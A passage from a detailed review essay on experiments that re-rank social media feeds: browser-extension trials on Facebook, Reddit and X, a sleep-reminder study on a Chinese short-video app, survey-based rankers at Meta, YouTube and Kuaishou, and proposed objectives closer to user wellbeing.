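Stray and colleagues report that the rankers together reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 on Reddit (about 11%), and increased it by 0.32 on X (about 11%). These small changes in minutes are proportionally larger because participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X on the computers where the extension ran.

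These pooled figures probably describe only the two bridging rankers. They almost match Stray and colleagues' estimates for those two alone, including the number of likes, shares and other actions. Figures for all five rankers would be unlikely to match so closely, since Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute. The likely cause is the statistical model, which compares people who enrolled on the same day and have the same starting date for their new feed. The researchers gave the control group the starting date of the bridging rankers, about a month before the other three began, so those three had almost no controls. The separate estimates for each ranker don't have this problem. They show increases on X for four of the five, though two of the increases are only marginally significant.

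The increase also came from a small part of the sample. It disappeared when the researchers excluded everyone who had used X for more than five minutes a week beforehand, who accounted for about a tenth of the daily records.

Even so, participants whose ranker demoted toxic posts spent about 16% more time on X and also liked, shared and otherwise interacted more, which counts against the view that platforms already get as much engagement as possible from their users. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume every platform has to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. X's own ranker may have been poorly tuned for these users, or tuned for phones, where most people use social media. The researchers don't know why the results for Facebook and X went in opposite directions.

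People spent more time on X under the new ranker, but neither their wellbeing nor their reported experience improved. The extra time is therefore not evidence that they liked the new feed better.

### What "worse experiences" means

Stray and colleagues describe the result for reported experiences inconsistently, as an increase in negative experiences in their abstract and as a small reduction in positive ones in their introduction. They measured a single index built from four questions about each platform. Two concern good experiences (a meaningful connection with others, and learning something useful or important), and two concern bad ones (something that affected the person negatively, and content that was bad for the world). The index fell by 0.038 SD, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to between the 48th and the 49th. This fall could come from fewer good experiences,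 more bad ones, or both.

Two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the fall. The project's lead suggests in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a Prosocial Ranking Challenge post about the results, that news about political opponents may be "just kind of a downer". The lead also notes that the team had no real chance to test the rankers on users and improve them first. Stray and colleagues also suggest that the rankers may have removed political posts that people valued. That could explain the result for Challenging Stereotypes but not for Add News, which didn't remove anything.

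The researchers also placed short surveys in the feed, one of which asked whether reading the platform that day made people feel angry, sad or disgusted. This was their closest measure of moment utility. Few people answered, and the estimated effect was −0.016 with a standard error of 0.282, so the survey could easily have missed a real change in either direction.

A feed can therefore improve by one standard and get worse by another. Add News made people less hostile to the other party but slightly worsened their experience. A company would reject the ranker if it judged it by the experience survey, but might keep it if it judged it by time on X.

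### Toxic posts, partisan posts and a choice of feeds

Before the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a field experiment that used a browser extension to hide toxic posts, reported in *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2022). According to Stray and colleagues, it gave causal evidence that toxic content attracts more engagement. Earlier studies had mostly shown a correlation between insulting posts and higher numbers of replies and clicks, which could arise because people write insults about subjects that already attract interest.

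This may not conflict with the extra time people spent on X under the ranker that demoted toxic posts, because that ranker also promoted constructive posts in their place, whereas hiding a post only removes it. People might miss the quarrels but still stay longer for better conversation. Facebook use fell under the same ranker, so the trade-off between civility and engagement may differ between platforms.

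Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), moved polarizing posts down participants' X feeds for ten days. This made them less hostile to the opposing party, by the equivalent of 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge later found a change of 1.5 points. These similar results suggest that ranking can influence attitudes when it targets particular kinds of posts, even though the chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on polarization.

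In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues had X users switch between the ranked and chronological feeds. Stray and colleagues describe the effects on engagement and political opinions as mixed, with no change in hostility between the parties. Together with the 2020 experiment, this suggests that removing a ranking algorithm is an imprecise way to change how people feel about politics.

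### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

The browser-extension trials changed the feed after the platform had ranked it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) instead studied a change inside the ranker of one of China's largest short-video platforms. The app had over 400 million daily users, who averaged about 1.8 hours a day on it. In the spring of 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed.

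From 29 April to 6 May, the platform added a fixed bonus to these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of users. The bonus made a clip more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it, and it ended for each user once one clip had appeared. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the bonus with 100,000 who were not.

About 18% of the eligible group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the other group. During the campaign, the eligible group's use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher than the other group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. The difference in total use settled at about 1%, then faded by the seventh week.

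Those averages include many people who never saw a reminder. If the whole effect came from the 16% whose exposure the campaign changed, their late-night use nearly doubled. That is a surprisingly large response to one clip of under thirty seconds in a feed of about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues note that far more drastic changes, such as deactivating Facebook or removing the ranking algorithm, alter use by roughly 20–50%.

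### How the recommender could have learned from the campaign

Luo and colleagues think the campaign filled a gap in the recommender's data. A system that seldom shows someone celebrity videos gets little evidence about whether that person likes them, so if it underestimates their interest, the error can last indefinitely.

Suppose the system shows a type of video only if it predicts at least a 5% chance that the viewer will watch to the end. It predicts 2% for celebrity clips, but the true probability for this viewer is 20%. The system never shows the clips, so nothing corrects the prediction. The campaign then places one in the feed, the viewer watches it to the end, and the estimate rises to 6%. The system will now show such clips even after the platform removes the bonus, and each one the viewer finishes raises the estimate further.

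Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration. In their account, everyday signals are too small to make the system change its policy, but the unusual data from the campaign did change it. The recommender then used viewers' responses to a message about sleep as data on what would keep them watching.

The content of the feeds gives some support to this explanation. After the campaign, the share of gaming videos in the eligible group's recommendations was about 4% higher than in the comparison group's, and the share of anime videos was about 2.5% higher. The shares of videos about books and cars were about 2% lower. Before the campaign, the types of video that gained share tended to appear in the feeds of people who watched a lot of celebrity content. A one-off reaction to a clip wouldn't change recommendations in this way. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control,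 didn't change.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share of gaming videos. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the recommender would learn most about people it had already shown a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant. The researchers also can't fully rule out that the celebrities acted as advertising and made people like the platform more in general.

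Habit could also explain part of the persistence. Extra late nights during the campaign could have had a lasting effect that slowly faded, as the phone-use bonuses did. Here the effect fell from 14% to 4% over two months. Luo and colleagues object that habit would repeat old viewing patterns and wouldn't change the mix of videos. That is a good reason to think the recommender adapted, but viewers may also have formed a late-night habit.

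They describe the outcome as a better match between videos and viewers, since people watched more of what the system recommended. The study didn't measure viewers' sleep, mood or satisfaction, so it is unclear whether the outcome was better for them. Some may have discovered videos they loved, while others may have found it harder to stop watching at two in the morning, which was the problem the campaign was supposed to reduce. A recommender rewarded for engagement would receive the same signal in either case.

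Any wellbeing feature that works through the feed faces this difficulty. The platform may intend a video as advice, but the recommender records only how people react to it. To prevent the reversal, engineers could exclude reactions to such videos from the training data, or track late-night use for several weeks and withdraw the campaign if use rises.

### Two readings of the null result on wellbeing

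Of the trials described here, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives the clearest estimate of how ranking affects general wellbeing, and that estimate is almost exactly zero. This may mean that the order of posts matters little to how people feel about their lives. Five quite different rankers all gave results near zero, and the pooled estimate is precise. The treatment was also strong enough to change people's political attitudes and their reports of what they had experienced on the platforms, so a large effect on wellbeing would probably have shown up too.

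Alternatively, the researchers may have changed too little of what people saw. They couldn't alter feeds on phones. Just over half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, while the extension recorded roughly 10 minutes a day across the three platforms. The extension also didn't move videos and photos without text, and it didn't change Instagram, TikTok or YouTube.

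A rough calculation shows how large an effect the trial could have missed. Suppose the extension reached 10 of a person's 90 daily minutes, and that the effect on wellbeing is proportional to the share of time reached. If changing the feed for all 90 minutes would improve wellbeing by 0.1 SD, the improvement in the trial would be about 0.011 SD, far too small to detect. The top of the confidence interval, 0.034 SD, would correspond to an improvement of about 0.3 SD for all 90 minutes, slightly more than the average benefit of psychological treatment.

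Everyone who answered the surveys had also been treated for less than six months. The bridging rankers had run for about 18 weeks when the January survey began, and the three rankers that added posts had run on Facebook for less than 12. The wellbeing estimate includes data from the pre-election survey, which took place only one or two weeks after those three rankers started on Facebook. Only 3,739 people completed the January survey, although the researchers had planned for up to about 12,000.

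The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a platform changed everyone's whole feed. There is still reason to doubt that the average effect would be as large as 0.3 SD, because leaving Facebook altogether improved mood by only 0.06 SD. Ranking could matter much more than that only if other parts of Facebook did people enough good to offset most of the harm from ranking. This is possible, since friends and groups do help people, but nobody has shown that they help that much.

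Both readings also depend on these rankers being a fair test of whether ranking can improve wellbeing. Four of the five were designed to reduce political hostility, and the fifth to inform people about the news. A ranker designed to leave people rested, or satisfied with how they had spent the evening, might do better, so the null result for these five can't be extended to every alternative to engagement ranking.

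### A design that would decide between them

Stray and colleagues' data could provide a first check on whether weak treatment explains the null result, because participants reported how much of their use of each platform took place on a computer. If so, the effect on wellbeing should be larger among people who use social media almost entirely on computers. If the effect is just as close to zero for them, the case that ranking matters little becomes stronger. But this comparison would involve fewer people, and those who rarely use a phone for social media are unusual in other ways.

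A decisive experiment would need a platform's cooperation, which the 2020 experiment had. The platform would randomly assign people to engagement ranking or to an alternative designed for wellbeing, and apply the assigned ranking to their whole feed on every device for at least six months. Researchers would ask participants about their mood during use, their general wellbeing, and whether they thought their time had been well spent. The sample would have to be large enough to detect an effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

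Such a trial would also have to separate the effect of seeing different posts from the effect of spending less time on the platform. It could add a group that keeps engagement ranking but has a daily time limit, set so that its total use matches the new-ranker group's. If both groups feel better than people with the ordinary feed by the same amount, the benefit probably comes from using the platform less. If only the new-ranker group feels better, the benefit comes from the different posts.

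The sleep-reminder experiment suggests that a platform would also have to train a separate model for each group. Recommenders usually learn from all their users together, so what the system learns from one group can change the other group's feeds and make the two groups look more alike than they should. Even with separate models, the trial would miss changes in what people write, a limit that Milli and colleagues also see in the 2020 experiment. Assigning whole communities, such as all the users in a country or at a university, to the same ranker would give authors a reason to adapt. But the platform would then have far fewer units to compare, so it would probably need one trial that assigns individuals, to measure small effects on readers, and another that assigns communities, to find out what happens when authors change too.

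## Platform tests of ranking by survey answers

Platforms can change the whole feed on every device for millions of users without a browser extension. Several have done so to test rankers that use survey answers as well as behaviour. But the companies mostly ask whether a video was interesting or satisfying, and they judge the new ranker largely by whether people watch more and come back.

### From survey answers to a ranking signal

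In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey (UTIS), which it uses to rank videos on Facebook Reels. Each day the company randomly selects some viewing sessions and shows one question in the feed: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Random selection includes users who rarely like or comment, whereas most likes and comments come from a small, very active group.

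Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that a short-video platform showed a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of views and got responses to fewer than 2% of those questions, or less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

The company then has to correct for who answers. Suppose it shows the question to 100 heavy users and 100 light users. Twenty heavy users answer, 16 of them favourably, and five light users answer, two favourably. The raw share of favourable answers is 18 out of 25, or 72%. But each heavy user who answered stands for 5 people and each light user for 20, so the weighted share is (16 × 5 + 2 × 20)/200, or 60%. Weighting corrects only for differences the company has recorded. If light users who enjoy a video are more likely to answer than light users who don't, 60% is still too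 high.

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, applied a correction of this kind to a model that predicts satisfaction. They report that ranking by the corrected predictions raised user satisfaction in live A/B tests.

Next, the company trains a model to predict what people would have answered about videos they weren't asked about. Meta's model, which it calls a "Perception Layer", takes the main ranker's existing predictions as inputs, along with other information about the viewer and the video. It sorts the five possible answers into two classes, match or no match, and outputs the probability of a match. The model therefore needs the few survey answers only to learn which patterns of behaviour go with reported interest. It might learn, for instance, that a long view without a like or a follow is a weaker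 sign of interest than a shorter view with both.

Such predictions are rough. One platform told the workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

Meta adds the predicted probability to the formula that scores each video. A high probability gives the video a modest boost, and a low one moves it down. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, to select candidate videos, because a good match can't rank highly if the system never retrieves it. Meta then A/B tests the new ranker against the old one.

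### What Meta's percentages measure

Before UTIS, Meta inferred people's interests from rules of thumb. When it checked these rules against survey answers, their precision was 48.3%, meaning that when the rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, that person agreed slightly less than half the time. The new model's precision was 63.2%, a figure PPC Land (2026) also gives.

Social Media Today instead reported a rise from 48.3% to more than 70%. It appears to have compared the old precision with the new accuracy (71.5%). Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right, including correct predictions that a video would not match. It was already 59.5% under the old rules.

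Meta also reports recall, the share of true matches that each method found, which rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Together, the three measures imply that viewers' answers counted as a match for about 39% of the videos in the test. We can therefore estimate how each method classified every 1,000 videos.

| Calculated from Meta's percentages | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted matches | 369 | 411 |
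| Predicted matches that viewers confirmed | 178 | 260 |
| Predicted matches that viewers rejected | 191 | 151 |
| True matches missed | 215 | 133 |

Predicting "no match" for every video would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rules were, so accuracy is a poor main measure here. The new model is still an improvement because it finds more of the videos people want and predicts fewer false matches, though more than a third of the matches it predicts are wrong.

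Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. In its post, Meta says that retention also improved, but doesn't say by how much, how long the test ran, or what the margins of error were.

The better ratings are the most relevant of these results, because they come from people who used the new feed. But *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that random assignment doesn't remove the problem of optional answers. If 60 of 100 respondents are pleased and a change leads 10 of the other 40 to stop answering, the share of respondents who are pleased rises from 60% to 67% without anyone becoming happier. Meta says it weighted the answers it used to build the model, but doesn't say whether it did the same for the ratings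 in the A/B test.

### Early losses and later gains

By 2024, ranking by predicted survey answers was common. Cunningham and colleagues held a workshop with 18 people from industry and academia, and five of the seven platforms represented said they already used surveys about individual items.

The participants broadly agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more users than chronological ranking does. They also generally believed that platforms can keep even more by also weighing quality scores, which are the same for every viewer. These scores might come from paid raters or from software that detects clickbait. Many participants had found that items with high predicted engagement tended to have low quality scores, especially in politics and health, so a platform that adds quality scores should expect to lose some engagement at first.

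In one test, Facebook removed many of the quality terms from some users' ranking formula. The terms that mattered most penalized clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it tested demoting trashy videos, with watch time falling and then recovering.

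The evidence on surveys was weaker. Several platforms said that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention but others did not, and that the result depended on the survey's wording and how they defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this point, although they state without qualification in their abstract that asking users what they want to see can increase retention.

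The wording of survey questions also causes difficulties. People often give different answers when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. Several participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

### Asking people whether they will return

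Two years later, a team at Meta published the kind of evidence the workshop had lacked. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The question appeared after a recommended video, whether or not the person had watched it, and had five answers ranging from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

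Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They asked other samples of people whether a video matched their interests, as in UTIS, or was worth their time. They then tested whether each answer helped predict if a person would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The baseline model already included the person's activity that day and over the previous 28 days, among other things.

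The table also gives the AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen person who returned as more likely to return than a randomly chosen person who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information in the model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Baseline and likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
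| Baseline and worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Baseline and match with interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. It helped most with people whose past behaviour told the platform little.

This isn't surprising, since the researchers asked people about the thing they wanted to predict. The answer may also depend more on the person than on the video. Someone who opens the app every night can truthfully answer "very likely" after almost any video, and the baseline partly accounts for such habits. But it doesn't account for plans, so someone about to go on holiday can answer "unlikely" after a video they loved.

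Meta says that ranking by predicted interest with UTIS improved retention, but in this study interest did not significantly improve predictions of who would return. Both findings could be right, because one well-matched video may hardly affect whether a person returns the next day, while slightly better matches throughout a feed may have a detectable effect across millions of people.

To find out whether the new question could improve a feed, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict a favourable answer and changed each video's score as follows, where p is the predicted probability:

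- If p is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount α.
- If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β(0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, the score stays the same.

If α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, which are invented settings, a video with p = 0.8 gains 0.1, one with p = 0.5 is unaffected, and one with p = 0.2 loses 0.09. The researchers set the upper threshold so that about 80% of boosted videos would deserve the boost. They aimed for only 60% with demotions, so viewers would have welcomed more videos like about four in ten of those demoted.

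In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. The like rate rose by 0.169%, and people skipped 0.188% less. The changes in complaints were larger. Reported content fell by 1.36%, and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. (Bakhshi and colleagues call these figures percentage changes in one place and percentage points in another. Sessions per user is a count, so percentage changes make more sense.)

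The effect on retention is tiny, about one extra session for every 3,300, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.056%. Even that could be worth having on a platform with a billion users, but it gives little reason to think the typical user's experience changed much. The fall in complaints is more persuasive evidence that the feed improved, because complaining takes effort.

The preprint, *Retentive Relevance* (2025), presented the work as a way to optimise for "long-term effectiveness and retention". The published introduction mentions only retention. The title still includes "Long-Term User Value", but Bakhshi and colleagues now say that a next-day prediction and a 14-day test can't by themselves establish longer-run value to users.

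### Satisfaction as part of the reward

YouTube has used survey answers in a similar way for longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which YouTube described ranking by predicted survey answers as well as by engagement.

A platform can also include predicted survey answers in the reward for a reinforcement-learning system. Because few users answer surveys, the system would almost never receive a satisfaction reward if it relied on actual answers alone. Li and colleagues describe two earlier remedies. One uses an imputation network to estimate the missing answers from behaviour, and the other, reward shaping, adds more frequent intermediate rewards.

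YouTube's "valued" watch time counts only videos that viewers would give four or five stars. Using it as a reward could change what a system learns. In a hypothetical case, one video would hold a viewer for 10 minutes and has a 30% chance of a high rating, while another would hold the same viewer for 6 minutes and has an 80% chance. A system that maximises watch time ranks the first video higher, by 10 to 6. If the reward is minutes multiplied by the chance of a high rating, the second scores higher, by 4.8 to 3.

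This reward is only as accurate as the satisfaction estimates it is based on. A reinforcement-learning system learns to show whatever earns the most reward, including videos whose predicted satisfaction is too high. If the prediction model has learned that people who press "like" are usually satisfied, the system may learn to show videos in which creators plead for likes. New survey answers would eventually correct the error if the company keeps surveying users and retrains the model.

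Li and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, built a system that learns from new answers continuously. Their question is "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers can answer that they are satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The main difficulty is that a handful of answers has little influence on a model that also learns from billions of views. They therefore train a small separate component on the answers and use it to steer the main ranker, by minimising

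L = L(behaviour) + λ₁L(survey) + λ₂L(alignment)

Each L measures a kind of error. The first is large when the ranker's ordering of videos doesn't match what people did, and the second is large when the survey component's ordering doesn't match their survey answers. The third pushes the main ranker towards videos that people called satisfying and away from those they called dissatisfying. The two λs set the weights of the survey terms.

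In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one and 0.53% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, respectively. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both, and seven-day retention rose by about 0.04%. As at Meta, survey answers improved without a loss of engagement.

Li and colleagues cite Kahneman's theory of experienced utility as the basis for their question. An answer given during a video is close to the experience, but it covers only that video, whereas total utility adds up every moment of an evening. They also defend the question by showing that satisfied viewers behave more positively towards the video than usual, which is some evidence that people answer sensibly. But the reason for asking is that behaviour can mislead, so this agreement can't show that the answers are right when they conflict with behaviour.

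The paper counts retention, time in the app and watch time as "user satisfaction metrics" alongside the survey answers, although the survey was meant to check that behaviour. Two later papers that build on the system also count such behaviour as satisfaction. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) concludes from gains in retention, viewing and interactions that its method fits "true user satisfaction". *DrEM* (2026) reports gains of 0.12% in time in the app and about 0.02% in retention, and its A/B results include no survey answers.

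### What an interest survey can correct

Survey answers can expose clickbait, because a viewer who clicks on a misleading title can then say that the video was a poor match, and the model will learn to demote others like it. Answers can also reduce the number of videos shown that many people watch idly but few care about. Meta says that UTIS led Reels to show more high-quality niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. According to Besbes and colleagues' model, this kind of shift could bring users large gains.

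Clicks don't measure how much a user gains, and these surveys measure it only coarsely. Meta reduces its five answers to two classes before training, and Bakhshi and colleagues treat "likely" and "very likely" as the same answer. A viewer's favourite video of the year and a reasonably interesting one can therefore get the same label.

Platforms can ask about harm more directly. *USM* (2024) describes a recommender that uses in-feed surveys about inappropriate content. After its launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the share of survey answers calling content inappropriate by 2.06%. Such surveys can miss harmful videos that don't look objectionable to the people watching them.

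Suppose a teenager with an eating disorder watches diet videos every day. She can honestly say that they match her interests a great deal and that she is very likely to return for more. She doesn't skip or report them. UTIS and Retentive Relevance would both tend to show her more, and her daily visits would count as a success in either A/B test. Cunningham and colleagues cite diet videos as an example of content that may be fine for most people but bad for a vulnerable few. They also mention that YouTube researchers described a change meant to reduce "unhealthy" content among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, a group that an average can easily hide.

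Less serious conflicts can also go unnoticed. For videos about subjects such as celebrities, technology and fashion, Bakhshi and colleagues found that the intention to return correlated more strongly with interest (0.65) than with whether the video was worth the person's time (0.51). So people may well plan to return for celebrity videos that they wouldn't call worth their time. For subjects such as learning and motivation, the correlation with worth was stronger (0.69, against 0.55 for interest).

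The launch process adds its own bias. If a company tries ten survey questions and keeps those that increase retention, it will discard a question that identifies videos people regret but keep returning for, because ranking by the answers would lower retention. The company could then publish a surviving question in good faith as evidence that satisfaction and retention go together, although it had selected the question partly because it increased retention. Nothing in these papers shows that Meta or Kuaishou discarded questions in this way. But workshop participants said that only some survey models correlate with retention, and several platforms had tried different wordings to find ones that agreed with their existing quality measures.

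### Whether return visits reflect considered choice

The platforms' answer is that people return to things they value. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of the "active choice to use the platform", and OpenAI has defended its interest in return visits to ChatGPT on similar grounds. The next video may start by itself, but someone has to open the app tomorrow, and by then they have had time to notice whether yesterday's visit was worth it. (Some proposed recommenders formalise this by treating return visits as choices of the reflective self.)

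This is a good argument for preferring retention to minutes or clicks. Facebook's users drifted away from a feed with more clickbait, although it took much longer than a month. In their phone-use experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also found that people predict their own use quite accurately, so most return visits probably don't surprise them.

But people can open an app without much thought. The same experiment showed that part of people's phone use comes from habit, and notifications bring people back at moments the platform chooses. "Sessions per user", the measure of retention in the Retentive Relevance test, includes every session that starts when someone opens the app by reflex.

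Even people who make a considered choice to return to a platform may not be better off for using it. The students who kept using TikTok, for example, would have paid to have everyone leave it. Retention fell when Facebook users got a worse product than before, but it can stay high when people would be better off with a different product or none.

The ethics checklist attached to the Retentive Relevance paper lists "optimizing for retention at the expense of well-being" among the risks the paper discusses, but the discussion never mentions wellbeing. Retentive Relevance argues there that optimising for what users intend can resolve trade-offs between growth and responsibility. The A/B test supports this only for the outcomes it measured, such as complaints, likes and sessions.

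All of these results come from the companies themselves. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis by Bakhshi and colleagues, who say that the data and code are proprietary. A company also has little reason to publish a survey ranker that failed, so the published tests may overstate how often better survey answers and higher retention go together. The reported gains could still be accurate, since most are small, several come with margins of error, and teams at different companies found similar patterns.

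Platforms have occasionally measured wellbeing itself. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between users with its "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. In a separate test, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction with the product under the new ranking. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative comparison with other people by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking changes typically shift measures as broad as general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

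A company of this size can detect effects that small without much difficulty. Under standard assumptions, an A/B test has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.01 SD if about 157,000 people in each group answer a wellbeing question. Meta's UTIS test covered more than 10 million people, so it could have collected that many answers if a few percent of them had responded. Harm to a minority is harder to detect from an average. If a ranker lowered wellbeing by 0.1 SD among 5% of users and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.005 SD, and detecting that would take about 630,000 answers in each group. If the company knew which users were at risk and surveyed only them, it could detect the same harm with about 1,600 answers in each group.

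## Proposals for objectives closer to wellbeing

Platforms that rank by survey answers still tend to keep a new ranker only if people watch more or return more often. Researchers have proposed objectives that aim more directly at what is good for the user. Some proposals try to infer a user's considered judgement from behaviour, one lets users choose which values their feed should reflect, and the most direct would measure wellbeing itself. None of these researchers have yet shown in a live test that their objective leaves users better off.

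### Value as a hidden quantity

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, represent value by a hidden variable V, because a platform never observes whether a user valued a post. V is 1 if the user valued the post and 0 if not, and each behaviour is treated as noisy evidence about it. The objective is then to maximise P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user valued the post given what they did with it. This replaces the usual weighted sum of behaviours, whose weights somebody has to choose.

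Suppose a user is as likely as not to value a post, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each behaviour multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the behaviour is on valued posts divided by how common it is on unvalued ones. If misleading headlines make clicks slightly more common on unvalued posts, a click might have a ratio of 0.8. It lowers the odds to 0.8 and the probability to 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. A share alone, with a ratio of 5, raises the probability to 5/6, or 0.83. If clicks and shares are independent among valued posts and among unvalued ones, together they give odds of 0.8 × 5 = 4 and a probability of 0.80. A post with a click and a share therefore ranks slightly below a post with only a share, whereas a formula that awarded points for both behaviours would rank it higher.

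To learn such ratios without observing value, the designers must choose one behaviour, called the anchor, and assume how it relates to value. Milli and colleagues used the "See less often" button on Twitter's notifications as the anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

People often click a notification to find out what it is about before rejecting it, so they may press the button more often on unwanted notifications they have clicked than on those they haven't. In a hypothetical example, they press it on 4% of the unwanted notifications they have clicked and 1% of those they haven't, which averages to 2% of all unwanted notifications. If they press it on 1.6% of all the notifications they click, then 1.6/4, or 40%, of clicked notifications were unwanted. Using the overall rate of 2% would wrongly give 1.6/2, or 80%.

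The same correction made a large difference in Twitter's data. The researchers started from a probability of 0.5 and fitted three versions of the model to three days of interactions with notifications chosen by an algorithm.

| Behaviour | Value if all behaviours are independent | Value if clicking doesn't affect "See less often" | Value in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
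| Watching a video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingering over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |

The independent version mostly produced negative probabilities, which the researchers set to zero. The multiplication in the example above is therefore too simple for real behaviour, partly because nobody can reply to a tweet without opening it first. In the full model, unlike in the invented example, a click raises the probability of value. The model also captures combinations that fixed weights would miss. A long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the notification brought the person there (0.906), but not if they were already in the app when they clicked (0.641).

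These estimates depend on rough assumptions. To work out how people treat notifications they don't value, Milli and colleagues compared notifications sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's. They warn that if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people would click its notifications more often for reasons unrelated to value, and the method would overestimate how strongly clicks indicate value.

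They also checked only whether the results made sense, for instance that a retweet counts for more than a click. They chose not to report engagement figures because they were trying to move away from engagement, and they list comparison with users' survey answers as a further test. With this anchor, "value" means roughly that the user wouldn't reject the notification, which is a quick judgement about one item. A different anchor would change that meaning, and some are worse than they look. People press "favourite", for example, to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, as well as to show that they like it.

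### Utility from the timing of return visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers at Meta, borrows the impulsive and reflective selves of Kleinberg and colleagues' model but infers utility from when users come back instead of how long they stay.

In their model, every session makes another visit more likely for a while. A moreish session causes a sharp rise that soon fades, while a useful one causes a smaller rise that lasts. The rate of visits at time t is

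λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

The sum runs over past sessions, s is the time since each one, and μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway. On average, a session's moreishness triggers α₁ extra visits and its usefulness triggers α₂. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and β₁ is larger, so the effect of moreishness fades faster.

The table uses the fading speeds from the researchers' simulations, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, and treats one unit of time as a day. The moreish session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and the useful session has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4.

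| Time since session | Extra visits per day, moreish session | Extra visits per day, useful session |
|---|---|---|
| Just after | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The moreish session and the useful session each trigger half an extra visit on average, so counting return visits would rate them equally. But from about 11 hours onwards, the useful session raises the chance of a visit more. The system fits the model to a person's visits and the content of each session, and estimates their tastes for moreish and useful content separately. It then ranks content only by their tastes for useful content.

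Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two sets if the effects fade at different speeds, the sessions cover enough kinds of content, and the content doesn't depend on when the person visited before. A working feed would break the last condition, because it adapts after each visit.

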